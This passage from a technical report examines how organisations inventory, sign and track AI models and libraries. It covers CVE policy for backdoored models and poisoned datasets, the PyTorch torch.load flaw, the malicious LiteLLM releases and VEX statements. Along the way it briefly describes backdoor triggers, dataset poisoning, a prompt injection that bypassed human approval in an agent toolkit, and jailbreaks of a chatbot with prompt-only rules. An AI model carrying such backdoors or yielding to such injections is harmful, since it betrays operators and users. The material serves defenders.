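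The insurer can require this of its own engineers, and can apply it to models from cloud catalogs by recording the Hugging Face repository behind each catalog entry. It can't make a stranger who publishes a quantized model name the source.

### What a signature adds

A publisher can also sign a model. In a typical scheme, a program hashes every file in the model, puts the hashes in a list and signs the list with the publisher's secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the secret key signed the list and that the files haven't changed since it was signed.

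This would stop a takeover of the kind Saraf and Balassiano demonstrated. An attacker can register a deleted author's name but doesn't have the author's key, so a server that accepts only models signed with that key will reject the replacement. If the server accepts any valid signature, the attacker can sign the malicious model with a new key and the server will accept it.

Signing also helps with record keeping. The signed list includes hashes for the weights, tokenizer, configuration files and any loader script, and an inventory tool can copy them into the record. If the record also includes the signer's identity, a team that hears of a stolen key can search for every model signed with it.

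A signature doesn't show that a model is safe. A developer who unknowingly trained on poisoned data will sign the model in good faith, and a malicious developer can sign a poisoned model too. A signature also doesn't help a team find altered copies. Quantizing a model changes the weights file, so the original signature doesn't cover the quantized copy, which is unsigned unless its maker signs it.

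A harmful model's signature usually remains valid after the publisher withdraws the model. A server that checks only the signature will keep loading that model until someone matches a warning to the record and takes the model out of service.

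## Who issues an identifier when the model or dataset itself is at fault?

Matching a warning to an inventory is much easier if everyone uses the same identifier for the same fault, as they can with CVE IDs for ordinary software. No organization routinely issues such an identifier for a backdoored model or a poisoned dataset, and security companies disagree about whether the CVE Program should.

### What the CVE Program counts as a vulnerability

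The CVE Program authorizes other organizations to assign most of its identifiers. There are more than 530 of these numbering authorities, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026), and many are suppliers that assign identifiers to faults in their own products. All of them must follow the program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), which define a vulnerability as "one or more weaknesses in a Product that can be exploited", with harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also includes conditions that let someone violate a security policy, even an unwritten one.

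That definition does not exclude models. The rules also say that an authority may not base its decision solely on the type of technology, and they give artificial intelligence as an example. An authority therefore can't refuse to issue an identifier only because the flaw is in a model. The CVE Program's *CVE CNA Workshop Session Summaries 2024* (2024) describe this rule as a change that opened numbering to AI and cloud services.

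The CVE Program's *CNA Rules v4.2.0* have since replaced the 2024 text, in which five other provisions matter for models:

- General-purpose malicious code is never a vulnerability.
- A product that someone has modified to make it malicious, for example by adding a backdoor, may count as one.
- Getting past a detector normally doesn't count, unless the product explicitly claims to detect the pattern that got through.
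- Products that are vulnerable because they share the same code also share one identifier.
- A vulnerability should get an identifier whether or not a fix exists.

So a computer virus can't get a CVE identifier, but a tampered release of a useful program can. A malicious model could fit either category. One built to steal passwords and uploaded under a new name resembles the virus, while a tampered version of a popular model resembles the tampered release. The insurer has to find and remove the model in both cases, so the distinction is of little use to its security team.

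The numbering authority whose scope fits best, often the product's supplier, gets the first chance to issue an identifier. If the vulnerability is already public and the authority declines or doesn't respond within 72 hours, a supervising organization called a Root decides whether a vulnerability exists. If it does, the Root directs another authority to issue the identifier. So a malicious uploader can't block an identifier by ignoring requests, but someone still has to request one. At the CVE Program's forum in July 2026, Daniel Larson of CISA said that reports now often concern abandoned projects for which nobody is clearly responsible for assigning a number. A model whose author has deleted their account would raise the same problem.

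### The AI working group

The CVE Program formed a working group in August 2024 on how to apply its rules to AI, according to Keller's *No CVE, no problem*, a blog post for the security firm Zafran. The group surveyed its members about which cases deserved identifiers, and the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2025) from that January call the results "surprisingly mixed". The members were also still working out their terms, including the difference between a model and a system. At another board meeting, a member warned that without clear guidelines, outside organizations might decide which AI faults get CVE identifiers.

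By October 2025 the group had drafted a playbook for organizations that release AI products, and the CVE Program's board was discussing whether to publish it as a white paper or a blog post. The minutes give two examples of what the playbook dealt with, deserialization bugs and prompt injection. Deserialization bugs are flaws in how a program rebuilds a saved model from a file, and they can allow the file to run code. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text that a model reads. Neither example is a backdoor in a model's weights or a poisoned dataset. The group told the board that most problems arise in applications that use models, not in the models themselves.

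Keller reports that one of the group's early conclusions was that a prompt injection generally doesn't merit an identifier if it only gets past a filter, but it can if it exposes personal data or reaches hidden functions.

Several recent documents on CVE and AI cover the use of AI to find or describe ordinary bugs, and don't provide identifiers for faulty models. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would let leading AI companies assign identifiers to faults their systems discover in products whose suppliers aren't CNAs. GCVE (2026), a separate numbering initiative, has published a way to mark vulnerability records written or analysed with AI.

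### What the existing records are about

Many CVE records already concern AI products. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) used AI agents to sort about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025 into three categories, with some agents proposing a category and others criticizing the choice. The agents classed about 1.57% of the records, or roughly 2,000, as relevant to AI. Two thirds of those (1.05% of all records) were traditional flaws in the AI supply chain. The remaining third (0.52%, or about 670 records) involved attacks on AI itself, such as those in NIST's attack taxonomy. Maugeri found more of these attacks from 2024 onwards, but several of the taxonomy's categories had little coverage.

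The shares are estimates because language models sorted the records. They also don't show how many records name a model as the faulty product. A record about an attack on AI can still name ordinary software. For example, GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* pages include CVE-2026-78379, a flaw in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, a package for building AI agents. A crafted prompt could bypass the step where a person approves an action, and then run code on the machine. The faulty product is the package, and users fix it by upgrading to version 0.8.5.

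The early precedents are similar. Cattell and Ghosh (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*, used a much narrower definition and counted only two machine-learning CVEs. They describe CVE-2019-20634 as the first identifier for an issue caused by a machine-learning model. Proofpoint's email security system returned the model's exact output, which let attackers copy the model with relatively few queries. Proofpoint fixed this by returning less information and didn't have to change the model. In the case of Cylance's AI-based malware detector, the fault was in how the model classified files. Researchers at Skylight Cyber found a way to get malware past it and received a vulnerability note from CERT, a coordination centre for such reports, but no CVE identifier.

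### NVIDIA's case against numbering models

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that this is how it should be. Its reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. CVE identifiers exist to track separate, fixable weaknesses, so that users can find and repair them.
2. A weights file is a static set of numbers that a framework loads. The exploitable weaknesses are in the code around it, such as the code that loads the file or manages users' sessions.
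3. Most proposals for a model CVE describe a flaw in that surrounding software, tampering in the supply chain, or statistical behaviour common to all models.
4. A software flaw should get an identifier for the software. Companies should deal with tampering through supply-chain security, and with statistical behaviour through the design of their applications.
5. An identifier for the model itself therefore usually "adds noise without delivering actionable guidance".

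NVIDIA compares attacks on models to blind SQL injection, in which an attacker uses a website's input box to extract a database's contents one bit at a time. The database answers each query correctly, but the website is at fault for passing on the attacker's queries, so it gets the CVE identifier.

For any proposed model CVE, NVIDIA would ask whether the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the fault is specific to this model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it. It expects both answers to be no in almost all cases. Someone who copies a model by querying it many times is exploiting unrestricted access or overly detailed output, as in the Proofpoint case. If a model reveals parts of its training data, NVIDIA recommends system-level protections, such as monitoring queries. It treats images altered to fool a classifier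 the same way, because the application should have detected or limited such inputs.

The argument is convincing for these attacks. A warning that language models can memorize their training data would match every language model in the insurer's inventory without identifying what the team should change.

The argument is much weaker for tampering. NVIDIA recommends tracing where data came from and checking that files are authentic, which can keep a tampered model out but doesn't alert a company that already has one. That alert requires a published notice that identifies the model, and NVIDIA doesn't say who should publish it.

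NVIDIA allows one exception. If an attacker poisons training data and plants a reproducible backdoor, the resulting weights are a distinct, trackable artifact, and such a model "may warrant CVE-level tracking". NVIDIA adds that even then, supply-chain measures are often the better answer.

### The case for including them

Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026) also observes that the CVE Program has tracked vulnerabilities and left out malicious components, but treats this as a defect. It argues that leaving out backdoored models and poisoned datasets creates "security blind spots". The existing system is designed for faults that a patch or a change of settings can fix. Attacks on a model's training may have no such fix and can stay hidden for a long time.

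The company wants to add new standards for AI faults to the CVE Program because the security industry already uses it. The company also supports the US government's plan for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, through which operators of critical infrastructure would share warnings about AI threats.

Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, doesn't cite an incident in which a missing identifier delayed a response. Its list of threats also includes attacks that extract training data through a model's answers, but it doesn't address NVIDIA's objection that such attacks shouldn't get identifiers because they work on models in general. The case for assigning identifiers to specific harmful files is stronger. The two companies agree more on this than their titles suggest, since NVIDIA's exception already covers some of those files.

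Cattell and Ghosh would prefer a separate process called Coordinated Flaw Disclosure. Every model makes mistakes, so a single bad output proves little, and reports about models often have to meet a statistical standard that software bug reports don't. To fix a flaw, the developer may also have to retrain the model or redefine its purpose. Under their proposal, adjudicators would decide which reported flaws are valid, and these could include social harms such as bias. A response team would then have another list to check, and much of it would be unrelated to security.

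### Three test cases

Suppose an attacker uploads a checkpoint in Python's pickle format, which can hold code that runs when a program opens the file. NVIDIA would assign any CVE identifier to the framework, and notes that converting the model to a safe format removes the risk. Under the 2024 rules, the attacker's code can't be a vulnerability, so the checkpoint itself might qualify for an identifier only if it were a tampered version of a legitimate model.

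An identifier for the framework helps companies fix the vulnerability, but it doesn't identify the attacker's file. If the insurer's team searched for the framework's CVE, it would find every server with the affected version, including those that had loaded only harmless models. Upgrading the framework wouldn't recover passwords that the code had already stolen. The team also needs an identifier for the file, as Palo Alto Networks' argument implies, though the file would fit better in a list of malware than in a list of vulnerabilities.

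The backdoored `acme/summarizer` from the earlier example contains no hostile code, and the framework works correctly. The answer to both of NVIDIA's questions is yes, because the model acts against its intended purpose when the trigger appears, and the fault is in this particular set of weights. An identifier would be useful because the warning could use it to link the repository name, the harmful commits and all the file hashes. If authorities treated weights like code, the rule about shared code would even allow the same identifier to cover a quantized copy.

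Getting that identifier could still be difficult. The 2024 rules leave the decision on modified products to the authority. They are less clear about a model whose developer planted the backdoor from the start, because nobody modified that model. An authority also needs reasonable evidence that a vulnerability exists, which is hard to supply for a backdoor if nobody knows the trigger.

If someone had instead planted the harmful examples in a public dataset, such as the "open-helpdesk" data behind the insurer's adapter, NVIDIA's exception would apply only to the weights trained on that data. Ten models backdoored this way could then each have an identifier while the dataset had none. Palo Alto Networks counts poisoned datasets among the harmful artifacts that need tracking. Tracking the dataset itself suits an inventory better, because a team could follow its recorded links to models that nobody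 has tested yet.

The case for an identifier is weakest for a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules) that works on a dozen models from different developers. Nobody has tampered with those models, so the argument about harmful artifacts doesn't apply. No single developer can issue a fix for all of them, and a search for affected models would return much of the inventory.

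A jailbreak of one product is different. PointGuard AI's *Millie Chatbot Prompt Injection Vulnerability (CVE-2026-4399)* describes a chatbot whose safety rules were only instructions in its prompt, with nothing to enforce them. Attackers could get restricted answers with confusingly worded requests. A strict authority might have rejected this as a failed detector, but the identifier is at least useful, because it names one product that customers can look up and its maker can change. It also fits NVIDIA's view that the CVE belongs to the application.

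### OpenAI's policy for its own products

An AI company that is also a numbering authority has considerable influence over which of its own faults get identifiers. OpenAI (2025) generally assigns CVE identifiers to exploitable, important vulnerabilities in software it distributes, including those that users must act to resolve. It generally doesn't assign them to faults on its own servers. Its policy excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other problems with model output, which OpenAI asks people to report through separate channels.

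OpenAI offers most of its models over the internet, so the policy rules out identifiers for most faults a customer might encounter in them. If OpenAI found and fixed a fault in a rented model, the insurer's inventory might list that model correctly and still have no CVE record to match. The policy doesn't mention downloadable weights, so it is unclear whether they count as distributed software.

Microsoft and Google, by contrast, publish CVEs for vulnerabilities in their cloud services even when customers don't need to do anything about them. The CVE Program's minutes call these "No Action CVEs". If suppliers of rented models did the same, response teams would at least learn that there had been a problem and when.

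### Other sources of numbers

The closest thing to a list of malicious models is the list of malicious packages kept by OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security. It includes packages that imitate popular ones, packages released through hijacked accounts, and malicious prebuilt programs. Each report has an identifier that begins with `MAL-`. OpenSSF accepts packages because they are malicious and excludes ordinary vulnerability reports, which is the reverse of the CVE Program's approach.

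In *Detecting Malicious Packages using the OSV API*, Douglas (2026) tested the list on the tampered release of LiteLLM. He generated a CycloneDX bill of materials for a small Python project, and a scanner matched it to MAL-2026-2144. Douglas says most malicious packages are classified within three days, so he advises developers to wait at least that long before installing new releases.

OpenSSF publishes `MAL-` reports in the Open Source Vulnerability (OSV) format and accepts only packages from the ecosystems listed in that format's schema, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. A malicious Hugging Face repository can therefore get a `MAL-` number only if the schema lists Hugging Face. OpenSSF's description of the project mentions neither models nor datasets, and the four outside collections it names cover only npm and PyPI. A security team should check the schema before treating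 an empty search result for a model as a sign that the model is safe.

GitHub is a CVE numbering authority and had published more than 7,000 CVE identifiers in 2026 by the time of Cybersecurity Dive's report. It also hosts advisories with its own `GHSA-` numbers. Expel's *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story headlines are scarier than reality* includes one for a command injection flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which corresponds to CVE-2025-54795 and was fixed in version 1.0.20. The process is the same for AI software as for any other program. GitHub also publishes malware advisories, which OpenSSF uses as a source for npm. An advisory could cover a loader script that a developer keeps on GitHub, but the model's weights are usually stored elsewhere.

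The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) is more relevant to faults in models and datasets. Keller describes it as building a taxonomy of AI failures at different stages of development, which would include both. He doesn't regard any of the current efforts as a universal registry. An AVID entry helps a team with an inventory only if it identifies the affected artifact precisely, with a purl or hash.

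GCVE copies CVE records into its own numbering, but this doesn't fill the gap, because a model without a CVE record has no copy there either. For example, it lists the flaw in Amazon's package as GCVE-0-2026-78379, which is the CVE number with a new prefix. Numbers from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) can also mislead a search, because they identify types of weakness, such as prompt injection, and unrelated products with the same type of flaw share a number. CWE groups some of these types in a collection called *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, and warns on its page against using the collection's own number for real vulnerabilities.

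More organizations may start to issue identifiers for AI faults. SecurityBrief US reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has become a numbering authority, though initially only for its own software tools. Its CSAI Foundation is organizing work on the gaps that AI agents expose in the CVE system.

Until there is a shared list, companies have to number some faults themselves. Keller advises them to keep an internal register of AI weaknesses that have no CVE identifier and to sort the entries by published categories, such as those from OWASP. The insurer could record the backdoored summarizer as "AI-2026-014" and use that number in every ticket and report. Nobody outside the company would recognize the number, and suppliers already use different labels for the same problem. The entry should therefore include the model's purl, the harmful commits and the file hashes, so that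 the team can match it to any later public warning.

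## How well do inventories work for flaws in the software that loads and serves models?

Flaws in ordinary packages should be the easiest case for an inventory, because a scanner can match them to recorded packages without any information about models. But the scan may return a long list of machines without showing which are urgent, and it can't find software that nobody recorded.

### A flaw in how PyTorch opens model files

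Programs built on PyTorch often open saved models with `torch.load`, which reads pickle files. These files can run code when a program opens them. PyTorch's `weights_only=True` setting is meant to prevent this, and the documentation described using it as safe. Ji'an Zhou found that a file could run code even with the setting on. The flaw became public in April 2025 as CVE-2025-32434.

OSV's *PyTorch* (2025), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, has all the details a scanner needs. It gives the purl `pkg:pypi/torch`, lists 38 affected releases up to 2.5.1, and names 2.6.0 as the first fixed release. If the insurer's record for its claims assistant contains `pkg:pypi/torch@2.4.1`, the scanner matches the part before the `@`, finds 2.4.1 among the affected releases, and flags the assistant as affected.

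Inconsistent names can still cause some trouble. GitLab's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) lists the flaw under "torch", the package's name on PyPI, the main public site for Python packages. GitLab has a second entry under "pytorch", the project's name. A database with only one of these entries could miss a record that uses the other name.

The Linux distribution Debian published its own security update for PyTorch, DLA-4389-1, listed in OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025). Debian usually patches the release it already ships instead of moving to a new one, so a patched Debian machine can have a PyTorch version below 2.6.0. A scanner that applies PyPI's version range to that machine will wrongly flag it as vulnerable.

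### Which systems are urgent?

The flaw has a critical severity score of 9.3 out of 10. However, OpenCVE also shows an EPSS score of 1.2%, which is the estimated chance that attackers will exploit the flaw in the next 30 days, and the flaw isn't in CISA's catalog of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited. A company with hundreds of old PyTorch installations needs a better way to decide which to fix first.

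An attacker can use this flaw only by getting a system to load a harmful file. The urgent systems are therefore those that have an affected PyTorch release and also load pickle files from outside the company. Suppose the insurer runs these four systems:

| System | PyTorch | Format of the weights | Source of the weights | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims assistant | 2.4.1 | Pickle | Public repository | Urgent |
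| Support assistant | 2.4.1 | Safetensors | Public repository | Routine upgrade |
| Fraud detector | 2.5.1 | Pickle | Trained in-house | Routine upgrade |
| Translation service | 2.7.0 | Pickle | Public repository | Already has the fix |

(Safetensors is a format that stores a model's numbers and their labels but no code.)

A search of the software list finds the first three systems, because all three have an affected release. A search of the model list for pickle files from outside finds the claims assistant and the translation service. Only the claims assistant appears in both results, so the team should fix it first.

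With a combined AI BOM, the team can run this search by following the links from each application to its libraries and weights files. If the company keeps its software list and model list in separate systems, both must identify each deployment the same way, or the team can't join the results.

The record also needs each file's format. A `.safetensors` extension is a good clue, and `.pt` or `.pth` usually means pickle, but anyone can rename a file. It is safer for the program that creates the record to inspect the file's contents.

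Ultralytics, whose image-recognition software uses PyTorch, similarly asked users in its *Community Notice* to upgrade if they could, and otherwise to assess their own risk and load weights only from official, trusted sources. A user with many systems can follow the advice about weights only if they know where each system's weights came from.

Even the joined search has gaps. If the insurer let business partners upload models for testing, a record written at release wouldn't include those files. If the translation service's engineers turned `weights_only` off, a malicious pickle file could run code there even on PyTorch 2.7.0, and a search for this CVE wouldn't find the service. A list of components doesn't show whether a program uses that setting, though a supplier could cover it in a VEX statement.

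### The malicious LiteLLM releases

The credential theft through LiteLLM, mentioned earlier, required something different from inventories. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious releases of the library, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to a publishing token exposed through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used in its build process.

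Accounts differ on how long the releases were available and how often they were downloaded. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. FutureSearch, whose engineer reported the malware, gives 46 minutes and 46,996 downloads in *LiteLLM Hack*. PyPI gives 2 hours and 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figures should be the most reliable because it took the files down, but FutureSearch also used PyPI's download logs, and neither explains the difference. Security teams can avoid the problem by searching a longer period. LiteLLM advises them to suspect any installation up to 16:00 UTC that day.

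The two releases also put different groups of users at risk. According to FutureSearch, the code in 1.82.8 ran as soon as someone installed it with pip, Python's standard installer. The code in 1.82.7 ran only if a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy, the part that passes requests to different model providers. A record that lists only "LiteLLM 1.82" doesn't show which case applies.

Many of those exposed had never chosen to install LiteLLM, because another package installed it for them. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend on it directly, and 88% of them had version requirements that allowed at least one of the malicious versions. Whether a user received a malicious version depended on when they installed the package and whether they had locked its dependencies to earlier versions. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations fetched whichever version was latest.

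The number of victims is unknown. In August 2026 the security firm CloudSEK published a list of more than 2,500 potentially exposed organizations, based on about 434,000 files that the attackers had captured. The Hacker News (2026) stresses that the list is not a count of victims, though the recruiting company Mercor has confirmed that the malicious releases affected it. CloudSEK's *TeamPCP Campaign Timeline* (2026) describes the 434,000 as potentially exposed build pipelines, but CloudSEK told The Hacker News that the figure counts files and theft events, not separate pipelines.

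No inventory search could have prevented these thefts. The machine-readable advisory, OSV's *Two litellm versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026), appeared at 16:15 UTC. PyPI had already deleted both releases by then, according to LiteLLM's town hall summary (2026). The advisory gives a purl and two exact version numbers, but a team could use it only to find out what had already happened.

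Unlike the search for the PyTorch flaw, finding the affected machines requires a record of what each one installed on March 24, because the stolen keys may still work even if somebody has since upgraded or deleted the package. In July the FBI warned that attackers were likely to use the stolen credentials long after the break-in, and told organizations to replace them.

Users who moved to a clean version could still be exposed to a different flaw. LiteLLM told users to go back to 1.82.6 or earlier, or to wait for a verified release, and on March 30 it offered 1.83.0. It later disclosed CVE-2026-42208, an ordinary flaw in how the proxy checks access keys, which affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, including both 1.82.6 and 1.83.0. A company with up-to-date records could find the affected installations with a simple version search.

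### Did a component list help anyone?

No affected organization appears to have published whether a component list helped it find the malicious releases. The available accounts describe other methods.

Comet, which makes tools for AI developers, describes one such response. It asked every engineer, product manager and solutions engineer to run a script that checked each Python environment on their machine. The script found no malicious copies, and the newest version on any developer's machine was 1.82.4. Comet also found that its automated build and test systems had exposed some test credentials, which it replaced within hours of the discovery.

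The strongest claim for inventories comes from SAP LeanIX, which sells one. Writing for the company in *LiteLLM incident*, Groves, Goyal and Butnaru (2026) say that the companies that contained their exposure quickly could tell which of their AI agents used LiteLLM and what those agents could access. They don't name any of these companies or say how many systems anyone found. They describe the usual alternative, in which every team runs a shared script, as "Thorough on paper, blind in practice". But Comet did something very similar and got a clear answer about its developers' machines. A larger company might find that harder, and a script wouldn't show which systems serve customers and which are experiments. LeanIX's proposal to link each component to an owner and a business process would help with that.

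ISA Cybersecurity's *Five Lessons Learned from the LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* is more pessimistic, claiming that organizations learned whether the attack had reached them only after five months, when researchers published the names. That claim is too sweeping, given Comet's response. ISA Cybersecurity recommends a dependency inventory that a company can search on demand, but reports no case in which one worked.

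### Software that never reaches the record

The LiteLLM incident also shows that inventories often miss software packed inside containers. LiteLLM's own container image was safe in March because its developers had fixed the version of every dependency. But a customer who built an image on the day of the attack without fixing the LiteLLM version could have received the malware. The customer's source code would list only `litellm`, so the team has to scan the finished image to see which version it contains. Deleting the release from PyPI also doesn't remove it from existing images, so a server could start an old image weeks later and run the malicious package again.

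A supplier's official image can also be malicious. LiteLLM (2026) reports that in October its own release process built and signed a malicious version, 1.107.0, and published it to its container registries as well as PyPI.

Temporary build machines are harder to check. They often disappear when a job ends, and if nobody saved a bill of materials, the log may be the only record of what they installed. LiteLLM published scripts from its user community that search GitHub and GitLab logs for the two malicious versions, and asked users to review them first. That was wise, because the scripts can miss an installation in several ways:

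- If a job's log is missing, they count the job the same as one with no match.
- Their preset search period ends at 12:44 UTC, more than three hours before the end of the period that LiteLLM treats as suspect.
- They look for `litellm-1.82.8` but don't match `litellm==1.82.8`, the form that uv, another popular Python installer, prints.

A team that ran the scripts without changes could therefore get a clean result after installing the malware.

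Developers also install software outside any build. FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* explains that the engineer who discovered the malware received it this way. His code editor automatically started an MCP server (a small program that gives AI assistants access to a tool) that the company had mostly stopped using. The command that started it, `uvx`, downloaded the latest LiteLLM because the server didn't specify a version. Nobody had built or released anything, so nobody had a reason to write a new bill of materials. The engineer noticed only because a mistake in the malware made it start thousands of processes and freeze his computer.

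Arnica, a security company whose product searches bills of materials, acknowledges this gap. It says a search that finds nothing is a good first step, but advises teams to also check every Python environment on every system and the caches where installers keep downloaded packages. A script that checks only the default environment would miss the others.

Code inside a model repository is the gap most specific to AI. Suppose the base model for the insurer's support assistant comes with a loader script, and the script's author copied part of an old open-source library into it. A scanner usually recognizes a library by the name and version that its installer records. The copied code has neither, so an advisory for the library won't match it, even if the copy has the same flaw. The script may also need other libraries, which an engineer installs by hand on the server. A scan of the insurer's own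 source code would miss both, because the script arrives with the model and the extra libraries are only on the server.

The insurer can partly close this gap by recording the script's hash and scanning the server after the model has loaded. The software that Radanliev and colleagues tested goes further by recording libraries as a program loads them, which would catch the ones the engineer installed by hand. It would still record the loader script as one file, so someone would have to compare the code itself to find that part of it came from a library with a known flaw.

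## What can an exploitability statement say about a model?

A search for the PyTorch flaw finds every system with an affected release, including systems that never open the kind of file an attacker would need. The supplier of such a system can report this in a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement, so its customers don't all have to investigate the same false alarm. These statements work well for flaws in the software around a model and for a tampered file that a product doesn't use, but they work badly for a backdoor because it is hard to show that a model's weights no longer contain one.

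### What a statement contains

CISA's *Minimum Requirements for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2023) lists the required contents, whichever file format the author uses. Each statement names one vulnerability, one or more products, and one status that applies to all of those products. There are four statuses:

- `not_affected`: the vulnerability doesn't affect the product, and nobody needs to do anything.
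- `affected`: the vulnerability affects the product, and the author must add a recommended action.
- `fixed`: the product contains a fix.
- `under_investigation`: the author doesn't know yet and should give another status later.

A product with no statement has no status. If a supplier makes ten products and lists three as not affected, customers can conclude nothing about the other seven.

An exploitability statement can identify a product by its version, a commit or a hash, and can also name a component inside it. Suppliers often name a component to explain that a library has a vulnerability but the product containing it isn't affected. A statement could name a model inside an application in the same way.

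The identifier for the vulnerability is a bigger obstacle. Every statement must have one, and no organization routinely issues identifiers for backdoored models. CISA prefers well-known identifiers such as CVE numbers but lets authors create their own if they supply a description. OpenVEX, one of the formats for these statements, allows private identifiers that everyone in the supply chain understands. So the insurer could use its own number, "AI-2026-014", in statements to business partners who have a copy of that entry in its register.

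A supplier, a customer or an independent researcher can write a statement. CISA recommends that authors sign their statements, which shows who made a claim but not whether it is true.

### The five justifications

An author who chooses `not_affected` must give a reason, either one of five standard labels or a free-text explanation called an impact statement. CISA's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022) gives examples for each label:

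| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `component_not_present` | The product doesn't include the vulnerable component | A product with no Java code can't contain Log4j |
| `vulnerable_code_not_present` | The product includes the component but not the vulnerable part of it | The compiler removed the function |
| `vulnerable_code_not_in_execute_path` | The product includes the vulnerable code but can't run it | An application used the OpenSSL library only for random numbers, so it never called the code with the Heartbleed flaw |
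| `vulnerable_code_cannot_be_controlled_by_adversary` | The product runs the code, but an attacker can't influence it in the way the attack requires | A logging function runs only during installation |
| `inline_mitigations_already_exist` | A built-in protection that neither attackers nor users can turn off blocks the attack | A device has a firewall that its user can't change |

The documentation for DevGuard, a vulnerability management tool, advises users to try the labels in order, because the earlier ones are stronger claims and easier to verify. If none fits, it recommends fixing the problem or accepting the risk.

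All five labels concern software. Each means that a component is missing, that some code can't do harm, or that a protection blocks the attack. None describes behaviour that a model learned in training. The working group that created the labels said in 2022 that its list was not exhaustive and that it might add more on demand, but the 2023 requirements accept only these five. CISA has since moved the 2022 document to its archive of outdated information.

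### Formats and their vocabularies

Several formats can carry these statements. One is the Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF), an international standard since 2025, which is for full security advisories. It describes a supplier's products in a detailed structure called a product tree. According to DevGuard, CSAF uses the status `known_not_affected` instead of `not_affected` and puts the justification in a separate "flags" entry.

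OpenVEX is a much smaller format, and OpenSSF's *OpenVEX* describes its files as holding only the minimum that CISA's working group requires. A complete sample in Chainguard's *What is OpenVEX* takes about two dozen lines to state that two builds of the program Git contain the fix for a vulnerability. It identifies both builds by purl, the identifier that OpenVEX favours. A purl works for a Hugging Face repository, but a statement about a single tokenizer file also needs a hash.

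CycloneDX users can keep exploitability statements with their bills of materials, but the OpenVEX project prefers to keep them separate. The project also notes that CycloneDX has its own status and justification labels, so a program that reads both formats has to translate between them. SPDX 3 has the same justifications as CISA but spells them differently, for example `vulnerableCodeNotInExecutePath` in its *VexJustificationType*.

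Publishers can also give the same label different meanings. In Docker's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)*, `inline_mitigations_already_exist` means that Docker has applied a patch to one of the container images covered. Under CISA's definitions, a patched image would normally have the status `fixed`, but Docker avoids that status because scanners may not handle it consistently.

These differences matter because software acts on the labels. DefectDojo, a platform for managing scan results, converts `vulnerable_code_not_in_execute_path` to "false positive". It keeps the author's reasoning in the description, but a wrong statement could still lead a busy team to overlook a real problem.

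### A flaw in loading model files

Suppose the insurer also supplies its support assistant to independent brokers, who run it on their own servers. Their scanners find PyTorch 2.4.1 and report CVE-2025-32434, the flaw in `torch.load`. The assistant loads only Safetensors files, which can't contain code, so the insurer sends the brokers this statement:

```
Product:          Support assistant 2.4
Component:        pkg:pypi/torch@2.4.1
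Vulnerability:    CVE-2025-32434
Status:           not_affected
Justification:    vulnerable_code_not_in_execute_path
Impact statement: The assistant loads weights only from
                  Safetensors files and never calls torch.load.
```

The insurer can justify this claim, but it has to check more than the main weights file. The adapter must also be in Safetensors format, and neither the serving library nor the loader script may call `torch.load`. If the serving library called `torch.load` at startup, but only to open a file sealed inside the container image, `vulnerable_code_cannot_be_controlled_by_adversary` would be the more accurate label.

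The AI BOM supplies part of the evidence by listing the format and hash of each file. The engineers also need to search the code for calls to `torch.load` and record which functions run when the assistant starts. For Go programs, the language's vulnerability checker, govulncheck, can do much of this work. It checks whether a program calls the vulnerable code. If the program doesn't, govulncheck can write the VEX statement itself, with the same label as the insurer's.

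CISA warns against assuming that a program can take only one path, because an attacker may be able to divert it. The easiest diversion here would be a new adapter. If the brokers can add adapters in any format, one of them could add a pickle file from a stranger, and the insurer's statement would be wrong. The statement is much safer if the assistant refuses every weights file that isn't in Safetensors format.

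In practice, only the insurer can make this statement, because it requires knowing how the assistant loads its files. PyTorch's developers don't know what files their users load. The base model's publisher can confirm that its own release contains only Safetensors files, but doesn't know which adapter the insurer added. The insurer also has to check again for version 2.5, since a new library could bring `torch.load` back.

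### A tampered tokenizer

Now suppose an attacker alters the tokenizer in the base model's public repository, and a researcher publishes the SHA-256 hash of the altered file. Version 2.5 of the assistant uses that base model, but the insurer's engineers have replaced its tokenizer with their own. Nobody has issued a CVE identifier, so the insurer creates a number and sends the brokers a description of the fault with this statement:

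```
Product:          Support assistant 2.5
Component:        tokenizer.json, SHA-256 b64d…
Vulnerability:    AI-2026-021
Status:           not_affected
Justification:    component_not_present
Impact statement: The assistant loads the insurer's own
                  tokenizer, SHA-256 a3f8….
```

The claim is true because the statement identifies the component by its hash. If the insurer had named the whole model repository as the component, `component_not_present` would be false, because the assistant contains that model.

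The insurer also has to check that the altered file isn't somewhere else in the container image. If it is there but the assistant never loads it, `vulnerable_code_not_in_execute_path` is the closest label. CISA uses that label for a vulnerable old copy of a program that a supplier keeps in case an update has to be undone. The claim would be weaker for the tokenizer, since changing one setting could make the assistant load the altered file. Readers would also have to accept a tokenizer file as "code".

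A hash that differs from the published one is poor evidence by itself, because the attacker may have uploaded a second altered version. A match with the file the engineers made themselves is better evidence, so the impact statement includes that file's hash. The hash should come from the file the server loads, not from the copy in the engineers' repository.

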